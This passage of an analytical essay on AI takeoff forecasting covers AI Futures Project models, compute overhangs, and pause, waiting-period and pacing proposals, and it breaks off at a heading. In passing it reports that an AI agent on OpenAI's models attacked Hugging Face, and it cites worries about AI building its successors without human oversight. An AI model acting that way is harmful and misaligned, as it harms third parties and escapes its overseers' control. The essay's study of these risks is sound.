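Feedback is at least as strong as *AI 2027*'s median in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a "superhuman coder" in 2027. This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder, because it requires AI to match a large team of the company's best programmers, all working at 30 times their normal speed.

These percentages measure the strength of the feedback, not the length of takeoff. In the full model, the company's computing power also grows and coding improves, so takeoff is shorter than b alone would suggest. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 26% of simulations get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year.

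One of the two reasons the AI Futures Project gives for the correlation is that some inputs increase the effect of automated research both before and after the coding milestone. If AI contributes a lot to research, the milestone arrives sooner and the later stages also go faster. The effect before the milestone can move its date by years. With median inputs, the project's new model predicts a superhuman coder almost five years later than one version of the old model did, and about two of those years come from reducing AI's contribution before that point.

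The other reason is that the forecasters linked the two kinds of skill in the model, so simulations in which coding ability improves quickly also tend to have research taste improving quickly. The link is a reasonable guess because the same advances in training could help with both, but it could be wrong. A computer can check the answers to many coding problems, while it may take months to learn whether an experiment was a good idea. METR found that models lag on tasks requiring judgement, which suggests that coding could improve quickly while taste improves slowly. Takeoff would then start early but be slow.

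Davidson and the AI Futures Project thus agree on the direction of the correlation, but partly because both assumed it. The size of the effect in either model is weak evidence about the real world. The mechanisms behind the correlation are more persuasive, especially that AI can speed up research both before and after T1.

### What changed in the 2026 versions

The next revision moved the dates earlier but changed the interval between them little. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reasons were that AI systems were improving faster than expected on METR's measurements and that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate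 of the task length an AI must handle to automate coding from three years of human work to one.

In the effort model, this kind of news reduces the work before T1 but does not change the gap. If E falls from 15 to 13.5 and g stays at five, takeoff still lasts two years, but it now runs from year 8.5 to year 10.5. Kokotajlo also made small changes that sped up his takeoff slightly. A forecaster who relied only on the correlation between early starts and fast takeoffs might have expected a bigger speedup.

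The AI Futures Project's Q2.5 update, from summer 2026, adds other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The forecasters prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median guess was that uplift stood at 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it doubled every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, the wait would be about 15 months. Faster doubling brings T1 forward, but by itself it is not a reason to expect research taste to improve faster after that.

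Another change affects takeoff more directly by adding a delay that earlier versions left out. A better training algorithm improves a company's AI only after the company has used it to train a new model. Including this delay makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, as a lower research speed-up after T1 would. The delay matters most when everything else moves quickly, so it should lower the odds of a months-long takeoff in the early runs more than it affects slow, late runs.

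All three forecasters think the model also makes some takeoffs too slow, because it leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Mostly for this reason, Lifland in December raised the model's 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder to 60%. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in 2026, put a random upper limit on the length of takeoff in each simulation, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, in case research involves delays that the model leaves out. These adjustments narrow the gap between fast and slow takeoffs, so the arrival date can make less difference.

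Halstead's method also shows how beliefs about T1 can change a forecast of D. He thought the model was too confident about early dates, so he lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He did this by giving more weight to simulations with late dates and less to those with early ones. If the late simulations also tend to have slow takeoffs, this makes his takeoff forecast slower, even though he has learned nothing new about takeoff. A forecaster who set the two distributions separately would miss this effect.

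### Kokotajlo's doubt about late arrivals

Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation runs in the right direction. In the December post, he writes that part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because vast amounts of computing power will have built up by then. Forecasters call this stock of unused computing power a compute overhang. The first methods to reach the milestone will also probably use the computing power inefficiently, which leaves room for quick improvements.

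In the effort model, an overhang would raise m, the research speed-up, in the hard worlds. The hard world with a gap of ten years of work has a four-year takeoff, from year 14 to year 18. If the accumulated computing power made research ten times as fast instead of 2.5 times, takeoff would last one year and end in year 15. That is as short as the fastest takeoff in the easy worlds, but it would start much later. A speed-up of five would make takeoff last two years, the same as the slower of the easy takeoffs. To cancel the correlation completely, the speed-up has to grow in proportion to the gap.

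Under the growth rates that Kwa assumes, the world's leading AI developers would have nearly thirty times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2030, but a growing population of AI workers would have to share it. In METR's simpler model, each human or AI coder has much less computing power than today if automation comes around 2030, and about the same as today if it comes around 2035. Later researchers would therefore be better supplied than earlier ones, which supports Kokotajlo, though they wouldn't have a surplus by today's standards.

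Davidson's analysis suggests that developers might use up some of the surplus before takeoff begins. In 2023, he estimated that the share of the world's AI computing power in the largest training run could still rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He expected only a factor of 10 to 100 to be left by 2030. If takeoff started late, companies would already have lost most of this quick way to scale up. Hardware might also be approaching its physical limits, so it would improve more slowly. The disagreement is about whether computing power accumulates where a new method could suddenly use it, or developers keep putting it into larger training runs as it becomes available.

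Some of the computing power could remain available for running AI rather than training it. Davidson thought that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems. Letting weaker systems think for longer, or try many answers and choose the best, might make up for a smaller training run. He estimated that this could bring full automation forward by about five years if AGI's difficulty matched his central estimate, and by more if AGI were harder. Such an overhang would shorten the delay in worlds where AGI is hard, as well as speeding up their takeoffs.

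The choice of milestones may explain part of the conflict. Davidson's correlation concerns the period from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, and if AGI is easy, little distance remains between the two. After AGI, the number of copies matters more. Under his central estimate of difficulty, developers could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time they trained the first one. But Davidson warns in the full report that if AGI needed less than 10²⁸ operations, they might be unable to run enough copies to speed up research much. An easy AGI could therefore arrive early after a quick approach but take longer to become superintelligence, and a hard one could do the reverse.

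Kokotajlo has said he trusts the AI Futures Model less on takeoff speed than on timelines, and that how to model takeoff matters more than the exact values of the inputs. His doubt matters most to people who expect the main milestones in the mid-2030s or later, because unused computing power has little time to build up if the milestones arrive within a few years.

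## What pausing or accelerating changes

A company or government that is deciding whether to slow AI down can only change how fast research goes from now on. It can't change how much research superintelligence requires, how large the gap is between useful AI and superintelligence, or which chips, algorithms and models exist today. So the only cause of a slow takeoff from the previous section that people can bring about on purpose is a smaller speedup in research after T1.

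Suppose the world is heading for the fast takeoff, with ten years of work to do before T1 and five after it. The table shows how some decisions would move the dates.

| Decision | T1 | D | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | year 10 | 2 years | year 12 |
| Stop research for a year before takeoff | year 11 | 2 years | year 13 |
| Stop for a year before takeoff, while unused chips pile up | year 11 | 1 year | year 12 |
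| Stop research for a year during takeoff | year 10 | 3 years | year 13 |
| Do research 25% faster until takeoff | year 8 | 2 years | year 10 |
| Do research 25% faster until takeoff, which halves the later speed-up | year 8 | 4 years | year 12 |

If nothing else changes, stopping for a year delays superintelligence by a year, and the extra year comes before or during takeoff, depending on when the stop happens. But if chips pile up during a stop before takeoff, developers resume with a compute overhang. Under the table's assumptions, this overhang doubles the research speed-up from 2.5 to 5, and takeoff lasts one year instead of two. People then gain a year before takeoff but lose one during it. Accelerating might do the reverse, shortening the wait before takeoff by two years and lengthening takeoff by two.

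### Altman's safest quadrant

Altman defended that exchange in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement on OpenAI's website. He sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors is slow or fast. He wrote that many of his colleagues considered early AGI with a slow takeoff the "safest quadrant". Coordination seemed easier if AGI came early, and a smaller compute overhang would make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

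Altman expected that the leading projects would need to slow down together at critical moments, so he wasn't asking for speed all the way to superintelligence. He thought they might at some point have to limit how quickly the computing power behind new models grew. He also warned that even a transition that started slowly would probably be fast in its final stages.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the argument step by step. Its two authors had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and weren't fully convinced by it, but they tried to write a version that Altman would recognise as his own.

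One argument starts from the claim that a slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer than a fast one with jumps. Developers hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, and this is more likely to work if the next one isn't much more capable.

They then argue that takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes soon. In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. Training also required so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it. These conditions made an agreement to go slowly easier to reach than it might be later. The overhang was probably small too. It could grow suddenly if chip technology improved or investors provided much more money, and a ban on large training runs would add to it directly.

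Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it for safety research, and also for regulation, since governments tend to regulate things that already exist.

Finally, people must be able to get through such a takeoff safely. The two authors thought developers might slow down once a test showed that a system was dangerous, and use the time to agree on a longer slowdown or make the systems safe enough. They said this was the part of the argument they understood least.

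They concede that a long wait followed by the same slow takeoff would be better still. If a four-year takeoff starts in year 10 instead of year 8, people get two extra years and lose nothing. The case for hurrying therefore depends entirely on whether hurrying makes the takeoff slower.

The forecasts that pair early AGI with fast takeoff don't refute Altman's claim. AGI comes early in them mainly because it is easy to build, and hurrying can't change how easy it is. His claim is about what happens to unused chips and to the chances of an agreement. Kokotajlo suspects that late takeoffs would be extremely fast, which fits Altman's argument.

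### What hurrying has to achieve

In the table, faster research brings takeoff forward by two years. If takeoff then lasts four years instead of two, superintelligence still arrives in year 12. If it lasts only three, superintelligence arrives in year 11, and people have given up two years before takeoff for one more year during it. That trade is good only if a year of takeoff is worth more than two years before it. If takeoff doesn't get longer, people lose two years before takeoff and get no extra time during it.

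One commenter on the reconstruction objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Someone replied in agreement, adding that companies probably have more direct control over timelines than over takeoff speed. This is a problem for the strategy, because a company can be fairly sure of bringing AGI forward by spending more, but can only hope for the longer takeoff that is supposed to justify the spending.

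Another commenter defended acceleration as a bet. In a world where the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, the commenter put the chance of survival at 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In a world where overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% with restraint. Nearly all of that difference comes from the guess that acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the second world. If restraint gave people a 50% chance in the first world instead of 1%, its average would be slightly higher than acceleration's, at 27.5%. The bet can therefore make sense for a company that isn't certain of a slow takeoff, but the example offers no evidence for the numbers.

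A third commenter considered what a pause would do. Hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to AI progress, on this commenter's guess, so a six-month pause gains six months now and loses three later. The likely reasoning is that chips keep improving during the pause, and that AI catches up by three months once research resumes. In the example, if those three months come out of the takeoff:

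T1 = 10.5, D = 1.75, T2 = 12.25

If a pause adds six months before takeoff but shortens takeoff by three, people have three more months in total. They are better prepared only if a month of takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another commenter in the same discussion thought takeoff time was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make the three lost months worth thirty earlier ones and the pause a serious mistake. The commenter who proposed the six-for-three exchange also argued that if safety research depends partly on the same discoveries as AI research, people who have paused will know less about safety when they reach dangerous capabilities.

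All of this assumes that takeoff hasn't started. If takeoff in AI research began in 2026, a pause today adds six months of takeoff, during which people can study the most capable models yet built. The time lost later is also takeoff time, so the claim that takeoff time is more valuable than time before takeoff no longer counts against pausing. The later time might still be worth more, since later models will resemble superintelligence more closely, but the pause is a bad exchange only if a month later in takeoff is worth twice as much as a month now.

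### The premises three years on

The reconstruction was right that the number of developers might grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI. He also says, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown that covered only Western companies would therefore cover less of the field than it would have in 2023.

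In hindsight this supports the view that 2023 was a good time to coordinate. It doesn't show that hurrying was wise, because the early start was valuable only if developers used it to coordinate, and three years later limits on the growth of AI capabilities are still mostly proposals.

Developers have become more willing to slow down. After the agent running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself. Several OpenAI researchers signed a petition calling for coordination. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement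 in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A footnote in the reconstruction had noted that later developers might be more cautious than those of 2023 if awareness of the risks rose dramatically.

The premise about computing power is harder to judge. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, a post published by February 2024, makes a reasonable complaint in its title, since someone who thinks AGI is safer with few spare chips has a reason not to want many more. But chips add to an overhang only if they pile up unused. A developer who immediately uses them for larger training runs speeds up progress now instead of setting up a sudden jump later.

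METR's findings at Anthropic raise a different problem. AI's help with research may have caused most of the recent acceleration there, even if the overhang has stayed small. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 without a slowdown. He cites a comparison by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that AI now boosts AI research as much as it does around March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario. If Jurkovic is right and takeoff started in October 2026, it will last less than a year and a half. AI would then have come early, as Altman wanted, but without the slow takeoff that was meant to make this safe.

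### Overhang as an argument against delay

A slowdown can store up progress in forms other than spare chips. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. If companies have to move computing power from capabilities research to other work, they can later move it back. If they are barred from training better models but can keep looking for better algorithms, they accumulate discoveries to use later. And if they have to wait before using a finished model, the overhang is the model itself.

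Larsen and his colleagues wrote this in response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He had suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Under a simple version of the proposal, better algorithms would pile up unused. A rival could steal them, or a company could break the agreement and return almost to the old trend very quickly. Companies could also cheat, for example with a model that never produced the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

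Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others. An overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. In the table above, superintelligence still arrives in year 12 if development stops while unused chips pile up, so the stop is harmful if a year of takeoff is worth more than a year before it. If the chips had raised the speed-up only from 2.5 to 3, takeoff would have lasted 1.7 years, and people would have gained a year before takeoff and lost about four months of takeoff itself.

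The harm also depends on what happens when the limits end. A government that lifts them gradually can stop developers from using the whole overhang at once, and if the limits last, nobody can use it at all. Slowing hardware as well would also avoid a compute overhang. A commenter on the 2023 reconstruction thought this might be easier than slowing software, because chip production depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few of its members could hold up the rest. The overhang argument is therefore strong against a short pause that applies only to training and ends on a fixed day, but much weaker against limits that also cover chips and algorithms.

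### Aiming at a date or at a speed

The 2026 proposals often use the word "pacing", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, build AIs above a certain level of capability. The proposals differ in which date they are meant to change.

*AI 2040*, from the same group, aims to delay T2. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its central idea is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, with 2040 as the target. If takeoff in AI research began in October 2026, it would last more than thirteen years under this plan, since choosing the end date also sets the length once the start has passed.

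A target date for superintelligence doesn't determine how capabilities develop before then. They could rise evenly until 2040, or stay level for thirteen years and then leap, and superintelligence would arrive in the same year. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow rules out the leap. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government impose such limits. Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had already suggested in 2023 that the leading developers could collectively agree to a yearly limit on capability growth.

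Growth limits are meant to change D. Suppose a law limits research after T1 to 1.25 times today's speed. It has no effect before takeoff, because research is still within the limit. Once takeoff begins, the law stretches it from two years to four, as weak help from AI would, so people gain two years of takeoff without losing any time before it. A growth limit also partly answers the objection that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. One company can't, but a government could if it were able to measure progress and enforce the limit on every developer.

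Amodei's proposed legislation includes a waiting period, which he calls "a control rod" for the automation of AI research. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. He is concerned about AI building its successor without human understanding or intervention, and that successor then building the next one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

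annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a rule of this kind might work. The developer sends an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact model and then has to wait, starting at ten days and perhaps rising to 90, before using the model for anything except safety testing. Training can continue during the wait. Blocking it as well would create an overhang of unused algorithms, and would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

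*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table gives the delay to each milestone.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
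|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | about 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay grows from left to right because the rule applies again and again. Each new model starts to help with research later than it otherwise would, so the next one also arrives later, and the lost time accumulates. A waiting period therefore moves the end of takeoff more than the beginning. If we date takeoff from the automation of AI research to the automation of white-collar work, a wait of 60 to 90 days adds roughly one and a half to three months to it. (Subtracting one median from another is only approximate.)

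The delay stays fairly small because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The AI Futures Project considered a much stricter rule, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Lifland's estimates are generous in one respect, since he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The two sets of results agree well, but they come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

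### Why six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company would not begin the run until at least January. It had been due to start in November, and the delay is at least six weeks.

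Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying Anthropic's pretraining run by six weeks, from November to January, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues its other research during the delay. Researchers can still use their current models and look for better algorithms. The January run can use whatever they find, so it should produce a better model than the November run would have. The company mainly loses the extra help that the November model would have given its researchers for six weeks.

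The effort model gives a rough idea of how small that loss might be. Let W be the length of the delay, and let m₁ and m₂ be the speed of research with the old model and the new one:

delay to later milestones = W × (1 − m₁/m₂)

With W at 42 days, the delay is two days if a new model makes research 5% faster, and about three if it makes research 8% faster. We would therefore expect a median delay of two to three days if a single new pretraining run added only a little to the pace of research. If the new model made research 50% faster, the delay would be 14 days. If all research stopped, it would be the full 42. This formula is far simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows that the resulting delay depends much more on what continues during the six weeks than on their length.

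Better pretraining may also be less necessary than it used to be. Larsen and his colleagues find it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher from existing pretrained models by improving only the later stages of training. In that case, delaying pretraining would not block the fastest route. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the delay, but he still considers the 14-day waiting period more important if Anthropic maintains it throughout takeoff.

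The delay moves the date by roughly two or three days, but that wasn't Anthropic's main reason for it. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that would let a thief run a copy. A LessWrong commenter, Roger Dearnaley, noted that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This could matter more than the delay itself, because it slows work toward superintelligence and adds to the work of making it safe. People could then be better prepared at T2 even if T2 hardly changed.

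### How much time a slowdown can buy

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time. They estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months, a third of the one-year minimum he mentions.

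Lifland thinks people need many years of slowdown, well over two, before they can be highly confident of aligning superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to it. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks advanced AI has very great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

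They disagree about how much time safety requires. But if Amodei is right that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, they can't slow down by a year or two and stay in front unless Chinese developers slow down too. Amodei's September plan includes coordination with China on safety, along with export controls. Lifland complains that Amodei's later essay barely mentions that coordination.

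Competition also explains why a six-week delay can seem both trivial and serious. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are a few months apart. It may be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position, but the date of superintelligence depends on when the first developer reaches it, so one company's delay can't move that date by more than its lead over the next company.

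A pause by one company could have a larger effect if others followed. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional version, in which a leading company stops capability research, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't pause. If the rivals keep going, the company falls somewhat behind and superintelligence arrives at nearly the same time as it would have without the pause. If they pause too, the whole field slows down. Irving warns that promising in advance to join isn't necessarily easier for companies than pausing, because they would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others were cooperating, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

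## Where public arguments have confused the two

Some of the confusion comes from the word "slow". In 2024 the LessWrong user Raemon complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people hear it as "late", a mistake Raemon had also made for a long time. Christiano, who popularised the term, expected both smoother progress and later dates, so his own views did little to separate the two ideas. Raemon feared that policymakers who were just starting to hear about takeoff would misjudge how soon AI was coming.

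The claim that a slow takeoff might be "even faster" relies on AI speeding up AI research, as in the comparison with a fixed research effort. There, the slow takeoff lasted four years and reached superintelligence in year 9, while the fast one lasted two years and reached it in year 12. So "faster" in Raemon's title means that superintelligence arrives sooner, not that the takeoff is shorter. The post also equates a longer takeoff with long timelines, which partly repeats the confusion Raemon complains about. One commenter on Raemon's graph described Christiano's scenario better, as an earlier timeline with a longer takeoff.

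### Whether to keep the word

Another commenter thought the terms were clear enough, because a steep curve is obviously different from an early one. If you could drive from Los Angeles to New York on Monday or fly there on Friday, the flight would get there later, but it would be odd to call it slower. Raemon replied that a friend who asks how soon you can be in New York will be baffled to hear that the fastest flight arrives at five and the slowest at two. The commenter answered that someone taking an ice cream cake to a party wants the shortest journey, even if it arrives later, because the cake is melting, and that takeoff speed matters in the same way. But the commenter accepted that "fast" sounds like "soon" in a conversation about dates, and came to think the terminology was bad.

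The comparison is fair if only the time during takeoff matters. But anyone who has to finish something before takeoff also needs to know when it will start.

Raemon was willing to bet that the term "slow takeoff" would have real consequences. A sceptic offered to bet that no US president would use it in a speech about AI. Raemon thought it much more likely that an adviser would misread a report and pass the mistake on, but the sceptic refused to count that. Neither pointed to a decision the term had already affected, so this part of the complaint is only a prediction.

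Raemon ran a poll on replacements for "slow" and "fast", including "smooth" and "sharp", "soft" and "hard", and "long" and "short". "Smooth" describes the shape of progress but not how long takeoff lasts. One commenter imagined that superintelligence takes 10³⁴ operations to train and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³. Developers who steadily scale up their training runs might cross that gap in a year. Takeoff would then be smooth and short, but could still be decades away. Another objection was that "smooth" and "soft" suggest that ordinary people will have time to follow what is happening. "Long" describes the duration, but several people found "long takeoff" too easy to confuse with "long timelines".

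Others wanted to replace the labels with numbers. One commenter pointed out that "slow takeoff" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and recommended naming a start and an end and estimating the time between them. This commenter cared most about the period between when senior officials start taking advanced AI seriously and when AIs become able to take over the world, because any unprecedented government action would have to happen then.

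Another participant suggested giving three numbers: the years until transformative AI, the years from there to human-level AGI, and the years from there to superhuman AI. Counting from mid-2024, this person's numbers were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a friend's were 4, 2 and 0.1. In the notation used so far:

Participant: T1 = 1.5, D = 1.5, T2 = 3

Friend: T1 = 4, D = 2.1, T2 = 6.1

The friend expects a longer takeoff but a much quicker ending, with the last step taking about five weeks instead of six months. Neither "slow" nor "fast" could express that combination. The milestones are still vague, but two people who use numbers can at least find out whether they disagree about the start, the middle or the end.

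### Alexander's "necessarily"

Scott Alexander made a stronger version of Raemon's claim in his 2023 review of Davidson's report, writing that in some sense a slow takeoff "will necessarily be faster" than a fast one. He was comparing how soon AI reaches the top of the graph, starting from today, so his claim is about T2, although it sounds like one about D.

The claim that slow takeoff necessarily brings superintelligence sooner holds only if both takeoffs require the same total research and AI gives researchers more help along the way in the slow one. But if takeoff is slow because AI helps less with research, superintelligence arrives later than in the fast case, so "necessarily" is too strong.

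Alexander's footnote defends only the narrower point that people will reach a sudden leap sooner if AI has been helping them. But a world can have both gradual progress and a sudden leap. For example, AI could gradually speed up research from year 5 to year 9 and then leap to superintelligence within days. That takeoff is slow if we measure it from the start of the speedup, and fast if we measure it from just before the leap. In the rest of the review, Alexander avoids this problem by following Davidson and giving the time between named milestones.

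### How the *AI 2027* forecasts moved

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a takeoff that runs through 2027, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. These statements are consistent because, when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

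The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model changed the forecasts of both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. With every input at its median, one version of the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031, almost five years later. Another version of the old model, in which the length of the coding tasks AI can handle grew more steadily, had predicted September 2028, which makes the delay three and a quarter years. Part of the delay came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and part from including the computing power that experiments need.

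The median forecast takeoff became longer, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI's research taste to improve more slowly. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median. It also gave very slow takeoffs a lower probability than the old model did, because it accounted for growth in the company's computing power. The forecast date of superintelligence moved later by more than that of the superhuman coder, because both the later start and the longer takeoff delayed it.

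The forecasters' own estimates moved less than their model's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026 both moved their dates earlier. The table gives their medians before and after that change. The April 2026 AGI dates are approximate. The intervals are also approximate, because the difference between two medians isn't exactly the median length of the interval.

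| Forecast | Automated Coder | AGI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | late 2029 | December 2030 | about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2029 | about 1 year |
| Lifland, January 2026 | early 2032 | January 2035 | about 3 years |
| Lifland, April 2026 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 | about 3 years |

Their timelines shortened by about a year and a half in April, while the interval hardly changed. The table shows that the two men disagree about takeoff speed as well as dates, since they are about two years apart on the Automated Coder and about four on AGI.

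According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in January Lifland expected the Automated Coder a year and a half later than the model's forecast with his settings, but AGI a year and a half earlier. His interval between the two was therefore about three years shorter than the model's. Someone who knew only that he had pushed the coding date back would probably guess wrongly about his AGI date and the interval.

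### What the news reports said

In January 2026, newspapers reported that the new model had pushed back the date of a possible AI catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* explained that Kokotajlo now thought AI would take longer to code autonomously, and so to speed up its own development towards superintelligence. That is a later T1, which leads to a later T2 as long as takeoff doesn't get shorter. In the new model takeoff got longer, so T2 is later, but the later T1 accounts for only part of the delay.

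The Irish technology site TechCentral.ie was more explicit, reporting that the forecasters now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s rather than 2027, and that this adjustment pushed superintelligence to 2034. In *AI 2027*, takeoff lasts about a year. If it began in December 2031 and still lasted a year, it would end around December 2032, so reaching 2034 requires a takeoff at least a year longer. TechCentral.ie may have reported the model's date fairly, but the coding delay alone can't explain it.

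The Independent reported that AI would take longer to reach two milestones, automated coding and superintelligence. It then quoted Kokotajlo, as if he were explaining the new results, saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his prediction was "around 2030". The AI Futures Project's record shows that he wrote this in November, the month before the model came out. It also lists 2030 as his median for AGI, which is neither of those milestones.

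The project complained that several articles had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings. Such a comparison can make the forecast appear to have moved later even if nobody has changed their mind. Some articles also presented the results on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although those results used Lifland's settings. The correction dealt mostly with dates because the articles had focused on them, but the project added that takeoff was at least as important to forecast and got far less attention.

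The headline of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) treated the later dates as time gained. If the new forecast was right, people had more time than the old one suggested, both before takeoff and during it, but the revision didn't add that time. A pause can delay superintelligence, whereas a new forecast only changes what people believe about when it will come. Likewise, humanity didn't lose a year and a half when Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier by that much in April.

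Even the forecasters sometimes used one number for both variables. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before its takeoff begins. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32 and the 12 months of takeoff become about 18:

Scenario: takeoff from January 2027 to December 2027

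At 65% of the pace: takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029

The start moves by eleven months and takeoff gets about six months longer. The new start date comes from extending a measured trend, but the longer takeoff assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow takeoff by the same proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't simply adopt these dates, partly because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

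In the summer update, Lifland and colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines, but their more realistic treatment of training runs made their predicted takeoff somewhat slower. A headline saying that AI was coming sooner would have been right about the start of takeoff but could easily have misled readers about its speed.

In November the forecasters brought their dates forward much further, and a new confusion appeared. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", 2026), reported that the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher had shifted by five months. That figure came from a calculation by Lifland and colleagues, explained further down in the article, that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by more. In August he gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving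 before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027, so his median had become earlier by about a year or more.

### What was faster than Altman expected

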